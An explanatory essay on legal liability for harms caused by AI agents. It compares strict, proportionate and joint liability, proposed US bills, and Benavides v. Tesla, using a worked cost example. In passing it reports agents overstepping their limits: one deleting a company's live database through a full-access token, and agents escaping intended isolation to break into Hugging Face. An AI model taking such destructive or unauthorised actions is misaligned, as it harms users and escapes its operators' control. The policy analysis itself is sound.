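A model's developer chooses its training data, design and safeguards, and outsiders can rarely find a defect in the model, let alone fix it. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) therefore calls the developer the "least cost avoider", the economists' term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

A provider liable for all 1,000 deployments in the earlier example would make the $20 million improvement without negotiating with anyone, and could recover the cost by charging each deployer $20,000 more. It could also add the expected damages to the price, so that each deployer would pay a predictable sum instead of running a small risk of a ruinous claim.

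In a commentary on a California safety bill, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the simplest version of the economic argument. Firms produce too much of something when outsiders bear some of the costs, and strict liability makes AI labs pay those costs.

Victims usually lack the evidence to prove fault, which is probably the best reason to drop the fault requirement. To prove negligence, a car rental business harmed in the PocketOS incident would have to find out how Anthropic trained its model and show what a careful company would have done differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this an impossible burden, because outsiders can't see the safety choices made inside a few labs.

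Causation is also hard to prove, because even a carefully made model makes some mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called *loss of chance*, under which a careless doctor pays the harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. In the running example, a provider that skips its precaution leaves the chance of harm at 10% instead of 6%, so it would owe 40% of the loss, or $400,000. Its expected liability is then $40,000, which equals the expected harm that the precaution would have avoided. A court would have to know both percentages to apply this rule, but would need neither under strict liability.

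Herbosch wants only a limited change. American courts usually treat a harmful AI output as a design defect and apply a test much like negligence. He wants them to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, for which product makers are already strictly liable.

### Weil's case, and disasters no firm could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced models as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, the legal category that covers blasting. A company that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it was careful, because care cannot remove the risk. Weil thinks care cannot remove the risk of advanced AI either, because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably do what their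 makers intend.

He also thinks negligence is too narrow a test. A court will consider whether the developer skipped some specific precaution, but seldom whether it should have released the model at all. A strictly liable company has to consider that itself, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent.

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

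Strict liability still fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. An article in Lawfare points out that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could do more. Even the largest AI firm would then be judgment-proof.

Weil's most original proposal deals with this through *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. He would use them to charge a company for a disaster that has not happened. Here is how it could work, with invented numbers:

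1. A model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year.
2. The provider has $100 billion. It can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and the other $990 million gives it no reason to take care.
3. The same weakness in the model has a 10% chance each year of causing a much smaller accident, which the provider could easily pay for.
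4. If a court added $9.9 billion to the award for the smaller accident, the provider would expect to pay the missing $990 million a year. It would start paying before any disaster, while it still had the money.

A provider could try to avoid the extra damages by fixing the cause of the small accident without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore make these damages highest where preventing the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely. He also favours compulsory liability insurance.

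Weil's method is a persuasive measure of what a provider ought to face, but it is much harder to imagine a court applying it. A jury would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, and most states would first require proof of malice, recklessness or something similar. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's method would set punitive damages at 990 times the compensation. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not change the constitutional limit.

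### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states published in July, would write the blasting analogy into statute. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and makes the developer strictly liable if the model causes a catastrophic harm. The bill counts four kinds of harm as catastrophic:

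- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- property damage of more than $1 billion within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months. The running example's single $1,000,000 loss is far too small to qualify. About a thousand such losses from one model in a year could qualify if they were all property damage, but an early victim could not know that the total would get that high. For smaller harms, the institute's product liability bill, by Tsalidis, relies on proof of a defect.

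A covered model must be able to work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on this scale. A covered developer is a company that controls such a model and has carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The bill puts this figure in brackets so that a state can change it. The Future of Life Institute's summary applies the threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. A company that has passed the threshold would therefore be liable for a smaller model too, if that model could cause harm on this scale.

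The bill makes all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, including a company that trained the base model and another that retrained it. Contribution between them depends on how much each company's work caused the harm. Deployers, agent builders, resellers, cloud hosts, tool vendors, users and universities are exempt unless they are part of the same corporate group as the developer. The bill thus combines channelling, which directs claims to one class of company, with joint liability among the members of that class.

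The channelling is only partial. The exempt firms keep whatever liability they have under other law, so a victim could still sue a deployer for negligence. By contrast, under the Price-Anderson Act the nuclear operator's cover pays the damages no matter which firm is liable.

Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Under the bill, a frontier developer that does so would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative for five years. The bill does not expressly end liability under its general rule after that, so the developer could still be liable after the five years.

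A contract term that makes another firm indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act is void. Clauses that limit liability or force victims into arbitration also have no effect. One frontier developer can still agree to indemnify another.

The joint liability clause applies to companies that worked on the same model or its predecessors, so it fits a chain of developers better than a chain of agents. Suppose an agent running one provider's model passes bad instructions to an agent running a rival's model, and together they shut down a power grid. Each provider could be strictly liable because its model was a cause, but the clause does not clearly make them jointly liable. A court would probably have to apply the ordinary rule for indivisible harm instead.

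The bill has no force until a state adopts it, and some companies want the opposite rule. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over harms of similar size. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore go uncompensated.

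### Three proposals in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer pays.

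Policymakers in Washington disagree about this. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" framework for federal policy under which developers would not be liable for third parties' misuse of their tools. Much of the harm people fear from AI involves misuse, so that exception would remove a large part of the liability Bessent described.

Members of Congress have made three proposals to change the law. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

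| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Treatment of other defendants | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Developers; deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | An ordinary deployer drops out if the developer is in the case and can pay | Introduced in September 2025; sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
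| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict: reasonable care is no defence | Reported outline covers developers only | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and users of agents that hack | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits | Developer and user each answer for their own conduct | Announced in September 2026; reported as introduced on 1 October |

#### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let a victim win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is full strict liability, because the developer pays even if it took all possible care. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which is the claim Herbosch wanted to use for bad training data.

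The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed its agent to delete databases.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover much ordinary software. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic and Cursor would both be developers, and Railway might be one too. The bill therefore puts the loss on suppliers in general more than on the model provider.

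The rule for deployers works in three steps:

1. If the developer is beyond the court's reach, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. It can then seek repayment from the developer.
2. If the developer is a party to the case and can pay any likely judgment, the court must dismiss the deployer when the deployer asks.
3. A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it stays in the case.

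This gives a deployer good reason to buy from a solvent supplier that an American court can reach, but much less reason to use the product carefully. For example, leaving PocketOS's full-access token in a file the agent could read was neither a modification nor an intentional misuse of the system. A victim might still sue under state negligence law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

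If the developer and the deployer both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. That wording is inconsistent, since a party that owes only its own portion is not jointly liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, omits the limit to a portion. In the running example, which reading applies could decide who bears a poor vendor's $400,000 shortfall.

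The bill covers financial losses, which the EU directive mostly leaves out. But its list of who may sue includes government lawyers and individuals, not companies, so the car rental firms might have no claim, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. Of the three proposals, this is the closest to Weil's position.

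Strict liability matters most for third parties, such as the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class. That person had no chance to ask anything beforehand, whereas a customer of PocketOS could at least have asked about its backups.

#### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy want to address one type of harm, hacking by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) also describes criminal and civil liability.

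Stanciuc describes the standard differently, as liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A company can fail to do that through ordinary carelessness, while recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it would have a better defence against a charge of recklessness than against a charge of failing to set reasonable limits.

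The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software or to a company that did not want the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He thought state tort law could already support some claims, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

### The running example with the provider liable

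Suppose the model provider owes the victim the whole $1,000,000 and can recover nothing from the others. It takes its own precaution, which costs $20,000 and saves it $40,000. It would also gain by paying for the tool vendor's and the deployer's precautions, if it could make sure they took them.

| Precautions taken | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
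| Model provider's and deployer's | $30,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Model provider's and tool vendor's | $32,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $62,000 |
| All three | $42,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $52,000 |

If the provider can neither observe nor require the other precautions, a 6% risk remains and the total is $80,000, compared with $90,000 when the deployer was liable and could not influence anyone else. Making the provider liable gives the lower total only because its precaution is the most effective one in the example. If limits on permissions prevented more harm than better training, it would be better to make the deployer liable.

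The provider's influence over other firms depends on how directly it deals with them. Anthropic could write conditions into its contract with Cursor, but it was not involved when PocketOS created its token at Railway.

The provider can use its prices to encourage the deployer to take care. The deployer's precaution costs $10,000 and saves the provider $20,000, so a $15,000 discount for taking it would leave each of them $5,000 better off. But the provider has to check that the deployer has taken the precaution, and if checking costs more than $10,000 per deployer, no discount is worth offering. If the provider charges everyone the same price instead, careful deployers pay for careless ones. Automated checks, such as confirming that a human approval step is switched on, are the most promising because they cost little to repeat across thousands of customers.

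### Deployers and vendors with nothing to lose

The most serious objection to full channelling is that a deployer that spends $10,000 on a safety check gets nothing back unless the provider rewards it. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who knows how often an AI tool is wrong and uses it anyway. It makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable in that case, because the doctor, unlike the developer, is there to decide when to trust the tool.

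Herbosch would make users' responsibility depend on how well they can understand the risk. A passenger in a driverless car can do almost nothing with information about its error rate, whereas a software company like PocketOS can decide what an agent is allowed to access. This approach would also give providers a reason to publish error rates, since a deployer can hardly share responsibility for a risk it wasn't told about.

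The law can take account of this and still have the provider pay first, by letting the provider compensate the victim and then recover from any firm that was careless. If only the deployer is careless, the chance of harm is 3% and the deployer expects to repay $30,000, so it spends the $10,000. The vendor still has too little to lose, but the provider will pay $12,000 for the vendor's precaution if it can. The total is then $52,000, or $70,000 if the vendor is out of reach, and the victim receives the full award in both cases. A court still has to decide who was careless, but the victim no longer has to wait for the decision or pay for the evidence.

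Neither of the two detailed bills clearly lets a provider that has paid recover the money from a careless deployer. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let a developer seek contribution only from other frontier developers, and would void any contract requiring a careless deployer to repay it. That ban makes sense against a dominant supplier that pushes all its risk onto startups, but it would be better to exempt terms that make a deployer repay only the losses its own carelessness caused. The AI LEAD Act would excuse a careless deployer unless the deployer had modified or intentionally misused the product. The Hawley-Murphy bill would hold reckless users responsible, but only for hacking.

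### Models that anyone can download

A provider that publishes its model's weights has no contract with most of the people who run the model and sees none of their logs, so it cannot offer them a discount for taking precautions. They can also remove its safeguards. In the running example, the best it can do is take its own precaution and accept the 6% risk. It often charges nothing for the model, in which case it cannot add the expected damages to the price.

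Supporters of liability reply that the provider chose to give up control. LawAI points out that a company cannot regain control of its weights once they are published or stolen, and recommends that Congress consider strict liability for their malicious use. Strict liability seems right for a model that could help someone kill hundreds of people, because nobody can prevent the harm after the model is released. It is much less convincing for everyday losses. Strict liability for every bad deletion by every copy would probably end most free releases by companies with money to lose, leaving mainly publishers from whom victims could not collect.

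The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem by making a deployer liable in place of a developer the court cannot reach. A startup that builds its agent on a downloaded foreign model could then owe whatever the foreign developer would have owed. This would give the startup good reason to test the model, which it can do as the deployer.

### A smaller supply of models

A strictly liable provider pays for all the harm its model causes but cannot charge everyone who benefits from it. Herbosch notes that early use of AI may benefit people who never buy it. For example, cars trained on today's roads will cause fewer accidents later. Suppose an agent's work is worth $60,000 to the deployer and $30,000 to other people, and only the provider takes its precaution. The total benefit is $90,000 and the total cost is $80,000, but the deployer will not pay more than $60,000, so the provider withdraws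 the product. Suppliers have left other markets when their liability rose.

Limiting strict liability to catastrophes reduces this problem, because it leaves ordinary mistakes to negligence and product liability law. But with a threshold of 100 deaths, a provider whose model causes 99 faces a much milder rule than one whose model causes 100.

Even if early AI agents bring wide benefits, it is hard to see why the people they injure should bear the losses. Herbosch thinks there is a strong argument for society to take on part of the risk in some cases. A government could do this by paying a share of the damages, which would keep providers in the market without reducing victims' compensation.

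## Making each party pay only its own share

Under channelling, a model provider can end up paying for the carelessness of firms it has never dealt with. Proportionate liability avoids this by making the victim bear any insolvent firm's share of the loss.

### The case for proportionate liability

In 1971 Aloysia Wood's fiancé drove into the back of her car on a miniature racing ride at Walt Disney World and injured her. A jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on Wood and 1% on Disney, and set her damages at $75,000. Under joint and several liability, Disney had to pay $64,500, which was everything except Wood's own share. Under proportionate liability it would have paid $750. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the larger sum in 1987 and left any change to the rule to the legislature.

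The usual defence of joint and several liability, that the victim is even less responsible than the rich defendant, fails here because Wood was fourteen times as much at fault as Disney. A chain of agents could easily produce a similar case. A large cloud host might omit one warning from its documentation and then owe most of a loss caused by a careless deployer and a bankrupt startup.

Proportionate liability also makes a firm easier to insure. An insurer that covers a model provider has to estimate how often the model will contribute to harm and what share of the fault courts will assign to it. Under joint and several liability, the insurer must also estimate whether every other firm that might share in a loss could pay its part. In the $1,000,000 award described earlier, the vendor's lack of money could add $400,000 to the provider's bill. This estimate is much harder when an agent picks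 its own tools while it works, because nobody can list those firms in advance.

The third argument is that proportionate liability lets a large firm connect to a three-person startup's tool without needing to see the startup's accounts. In the running example, when nobody took precautions, the poor vendor added an expected $23,300 to the other two firms' costs under strict joint and several liability, but it adds nothing under proportionate liability.

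This last advantage has a drawback. If two vendors sell equally good tools and only one buys liability insurance, the insured vendor has to charge more. A model provider that will never pay for a vendor's mistakes has little reason to pay the higher price, so the rule can favour uninsured small vendors over insured ones.

### Why American states changed the rule

American courts once refused any compensation to a victim who had been even slightly careless. A victim who won was therefore blameless, and it seemed right that the wrongdoers should bear the risk that one of them couldn't pay. Most states later adopted comparative negligence, which only reduces a careless victim's award. Juries then had to assign each party a percentage of the fault, and it became harder to justify making a defendant with a small percentage pay the other defendants' shares.

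Florida made this change in steps. According to the Florida Supreme Court's opinion in *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales*, the court first allowed contribution between defendants in 1975. It saw no fair reason to divide fault between victim and defendant while refusing to divide it among defendants. It declined to abolish joint and several liability then because the legislature was already working on the subject.

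An insurance crisis in the mid-1980s created political pressure to limit joint and several liability. Premiums rose steeply, and some towns, doctors and childcare centres could not buy liability cover. Businesses, insurers and local governments blamed awards against defendants with "deep pockets", although falling interest rates and earlier underpricing by insurers probably explain part of the rise in premiums. California's voters limited joint and several liability by referendum in 1986, and about forty states have now limited or abolished it.

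Florida's legislature first compromised by keeping defendants jointly and severally liable for economic damages if they were at least as much at fault as the victim, according to RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*. Under that rule, Disney, at 1% fault against Wood's 14%, would have owed only its $750 share. The legislature added caps in 1999, and in 2006 it made each defendant liable only for its own percentage of fault. The 2006 change covers strict liability as well as negligence, according to HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work*.

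A Florida jury can also assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case. In the Florida Supreme Court's *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), a jury divided the blame for a crash equally between the defendant driver and the victim's husband, whom she had not sued. The court held that the defendants owed only half of her damages for pain and suffering. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) require a defendant who blames an absent party to name that party, or describe it as specifically as practicable if its identity is unknown, and then to prove its fault.

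When agents of unrelated firms interact by chance, a deployer could blame the unidentified operator of another agent, and whatever percentage of fault the jury assigned to that operator would be deducted from what the victim could collect.

### Hybrid rules

Many states stopped between the two rules, and they did so in different ways.

In some states a defendant is liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches 50%, and in others only if it exceeds 50%. One percentage point can therefore greatly change what a defendant pays. Suppose a model provider and a vendor with $100,000 in assets are the only firms liable for a $1,000,000 loss, in a state where the share must exceed 50%. If the provider's share is 50%, it pays $500,000. If its share is 51%, the victim can collect the full $1,000,000 from it, leaving it with a net loss of $900,000 after it recovers the vendor's $100,000.

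California kept joint and several liability for economic losses, but each defendant pays only its percentage share of damages for pain, suffering and similar harm. A car rental business that loses its bookings suffers an economic loss, so if the firms in the chain were liable to it at all, it could still collect the full sum from any one of them.

**Exceptions for toxic spills and absent manufacturers.** New York generally lets a defendant with half of the fault or less pay only its own share of non-economic damages, but not if it unlawfully released a hazardous substance. Pollution often has many contributors, some of them bankrupt or untraceable by the time anyone falls ill. A chain of agents can also involve many parties, some of whom can't pay or can't be found. Another exception covers product cases where the victim cannot bring the manufacturer before the court and the manufacturer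 would have been strictly liable. It might apply to a company that sells an agent built on a foreign model.

**Reallocation of uncollectible shares.** A court first assigns each party its own share, then divides whatever one party cannot pay among the others, including a victim who was partly at fault. Suppose a victim who loses $1,000,000 is 10% at fault, a deployer is 40% at fault, and a vendor with no money is 50% at fault. The court splits the vendor's $500,000 between the victim and the deployer in the ratio 10 to 40, so the deployer pays $800,000 in total and the victim bears $200,000. Reallocation seems the best of these compromises for AI agents because it changes the result only when someone cannot pay and does not depend on one firm having most of the fault.

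### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida verdict of August 2025 shows what percentages mean in dollars. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

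The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera and made the car brake for objects outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

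| Compensatory damages | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% | $39.53 million | $46.9 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.47 million | $23.1 million | $42.57 million |

McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, according to their lawyers, Singleton Schreiber. Tesla's $42.57 million share does not depend on how much he paid them. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have pursued Tesla for the rest of the $129 million, less a credit for the settlement. Few drivers could pay the remaining $86 million, so the percentage rule probably left the victims without most of it.

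The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the judgment in *Benavides v. Tesla* to $242.57 million. This award weakens the argument that proportionate liability makes exposure predictable. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive rather than a share of the loss, and the jury set compensatory damages $20 million higher than the plaintiffs had requested. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business and insurance groups warn of "astronomical and unpredictable liability", even though Florida's proportionate liability rule had already cut the compensatory award by two-thirds.

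The percentages may also affect punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages a defendant actually has to pay, which would limit them to about $128 million here.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending there in August.

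A jury has no formula for comparing a driver's recklessness with a flaw in a car's design. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out in a brief supporting Tesla that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The jurors therefore assigned Tesla 33% of the fault without having to find that it had been careless.

AI agents add another complication because people also blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors accounts of harm involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the measure.

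Under proportionate liability, a victim can lose money when responsibility shifts to them or to a party that can't pay. If the loss is $1,000,000, shifting ten percentage points of responsibility to the victim costs them $100,000. Shifting ten points from a solvent company to a user with no money costs the victim another $100,000. Joint and several liability would prevent the second loss, as long as another liable party could pay.

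### Colorado's SB 26-189

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a statute on automated decisions, provides for dividing fault. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's broader AI Act of 2024. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

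The liability section applies when someone sues under state anti-discrimination law over a decision that an automated system materially influenced. It has four main rules:

- The court divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.
- A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.
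- The section does not create joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law".
- A contract between developer and deployer cannot make one indemnify the other for discrimination that results from the other's own acts or omissions.

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a vendor's software to screen applicants and unlawfully rejects an older candidate, who wins $100,000. If the court finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the vendor's share is $60,000 and the employer's is $40,000. A contract clause requiring the employer to cover the vendor's share would be void, although the vendor could still insure against that liability.

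If the vendor sold the software only for scheduling interviews and the employer used it to rank candidates, the vendor would instead owe nothing under this section. It could also enforce an indemnity if it had given the employer the documentation the statute requires. Intended uses include advertised ones, so a vendor could not easily escape liability by promoting its software for hiring and forbidding that use in the small print.

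The statute's text leaves existing law in place, although the law firms Davis Polk (2026) and Goodwin describe it as ruling out joint and several liability. The difference may be small in practice, because Colorado has used proportionate liability for most injury claims since 1986.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the ban on indemnities may lead both developers and deployers to test their systems, because neither can pass its responsibility to the other by contract. This effect is plausible if both can pay damages.

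The statute covers only decisions about people in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, and its division of fault applies only to discrimination claims. It gives victims no new right to sue. It would not cover the PocketOS incident, because the agent deleted a database and made no decision about anyone's access to these things.

Even in a hiring case, the statute divides fault only among developers and deployers, and has no rule for the share of a supplier that is neither. A supplier is not a developer if it did not actually know that its component had gone into a covered system, so the provider of a general-purpose model might not count as one.

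### The running example under negligence

Suppose that reasonable care in the running example means taking the three precautions, and that a court can always tell who skipped one. If two firms are careless, the court splits the fault equally between them. The table shows what each firm would expect to pay if it skipped its precaution while the vendor was careless and the remaining firm was careful.

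| Firm | Cost of precaution | Chance of harm if it skips | Expected payment, proportionate liability | Expected payment, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $20,000 | 8% | $40,000 | $72,000 |
| Deployer | $10,000 | 6% | $30,000 | $54,000 |
| Tool vendor (both others careful) | $12,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The model provider and the deployer take care under either rule, and this doesn't require an equal split. Under proportionate liability, the provider takes care if its share would be more than a quarter, and the deployer if its share would be more than a sixth.

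The vendor still does not take care, because it saves $12,000 by not doing so and risks only $4,000 (4% of $100,000). When the harm occurs, $900,000 of the victim's loss goes uncompensated under either rule, because no other firm is liable.

The two rules lead to different results if a court would also hold the model provider negligent for connecting to a tool without an undo period. Joint and several liability then makes the vendor's $12,000 precaution worth paying for, as explained earlier. Under proportionate liability, the provider would expect to pay only its share of the fault times $40,000. With a 20% share, that is $8,000, less than the precaution costs, so the provider would leave the tool as it is. The precaution would be worth paying for only if the provider's share exceeded 30%.

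### The conditions for relying on separate shares

The first condition is that every party can pay. A vendor with more than $300,000 in assets or insurance would expect to lose more than $12,000 by being careless, so it would take its precaution without pressure from its partners. All three precautions would then be in place at the lowest total cost of $52,000. The victim would still recover nothing in the remaining 1% of cases because liability requires fault, and joint and several liability would not change that.

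Courts also have to set the right standard of care. If a court treated the deployer's human check as optional, the deployer would save $10,000 by dropping it, and expected harm would rise by $20,000, which nobody would have to pay for. Tesla's defence relied heavily on its compliance with industry standards in 2019. If a court accepted common practice as sufficient care in a young industry, it would excuse every firm from any precaution that none had adopted yet.

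Finally, someone has to be able to prove who was careless, or even a rich firm may find it cheaper to take the risk. A supply chain of insured companies that keep good logs could meet these conditions. A chance encounter with an anonymous agent probably would not, since the victim may be unable to find the operator, let alone prove it was at fault or collect its share of the loss.

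## Which party can prevent the harm

As the running example showed, whether it is better to hold the model provider or the deployer liable depends on whose precautions prevent more harm. Choosing among the five rules therefore requires some knowledge of real agents, especially which firms can make them safer and at what cost.

### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when any of several people could have prevented an accident, the law should place the loss on the one who could have done so at the lowest cost, the *cheapest cost avoider*. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if everyone could bargain beforehand, they would pay that person to prevent the accident. Strangers usually can't bargain, but a court can get the same result by making that person liable.

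Calabresi wanted to minimise the costs of accidents, of preventing them, of spreading risk and of running the courts. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, describes how he hoped to replace the search for fault with simpler rules that hold the cheapest cost avoider strictly liable. This approach is attractive for AI because a court can ask who could have prevented a deletion cheaply without knowing why the model generated the command. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, proposes treating AI much as the law treats medical products, and a review of her work in the online journal Jotwell notes that the cheapest-cost-avoider test makes the "black box" problem less important.

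*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports growing agreement among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers, not users, are the cheapest cost avoiders. One caveat is that, in an AI supply chain, the party best placed to weigh the costs may not be the one best placed to act on the answer. Hirschoff and Calabresi's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) asked which party was best placed to do both. Reed and colleagues point out that users know most about how they will use an AI system but may not know its limitations, and that nobody in the chain sees how the whole system works.

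### When one safeguard is enough and when it is not

Calabresi's test works best when one party should take care and the others need not, as when two barges are on course to collide and either could turn. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, distinguish this case from others using the standard economic model. Let *l*(*x*, *y*) be the expected harm when one party spends *x* on care and the other spends *y*. The precautions are *substitutes* if more of one makes the other less useful (∂²*l*/∂*x*∂*y* > 0) and *complements* if it makes the other more useful (∂²*l*/∂*x*∂*y* < 0). In the running example, the reductions in expected harm add up, so the precautions are neither substitutes nor complements.

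Suppose a model provider and a deployer face a 10% chance of a $1,000,000 harm. The provider can add a safeguard to the model for $20,000, and the deployer can add one to its own systems for $10,000.

- **Complements.** The provider trains the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step, and the deployer assigns someone to answer. A question that nobody reads prevents little harm, and so does a reviewer who never receives a question.
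- **Substitutes.** The provider trains the model to leave live data alone, and the deployer gives the agent a token that cannot delete anything. Either safeguard prevents most of the harm.

| Safeguards in place | Cost | Chance of harm, complements | Total cost, complements | Chance of harm, substitutes | Total cost, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
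| Model provider's only | $20,000 | 9% | $110,000 | 2% | $40,000 |
| Deployer's only | $10,000 | 9.5% | $105,000 | 2% | $30,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 2% | $50,000 | 1.5% | $45,000 |

When the safeguards are substitutes, the best choice is the deployer's safeguard alone, and Calabresi's test correctly identifies the deployer. But if one change to the model protected 1,000 deployers, as in the earlier example, the provider could be the cheaper avoider. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that one central design change often costs less than constant care by every user, but that this is often untrue of deliberate misuse. A user can refrain from misuse at no cost, while a designer has to guard against an opponent who adapts.

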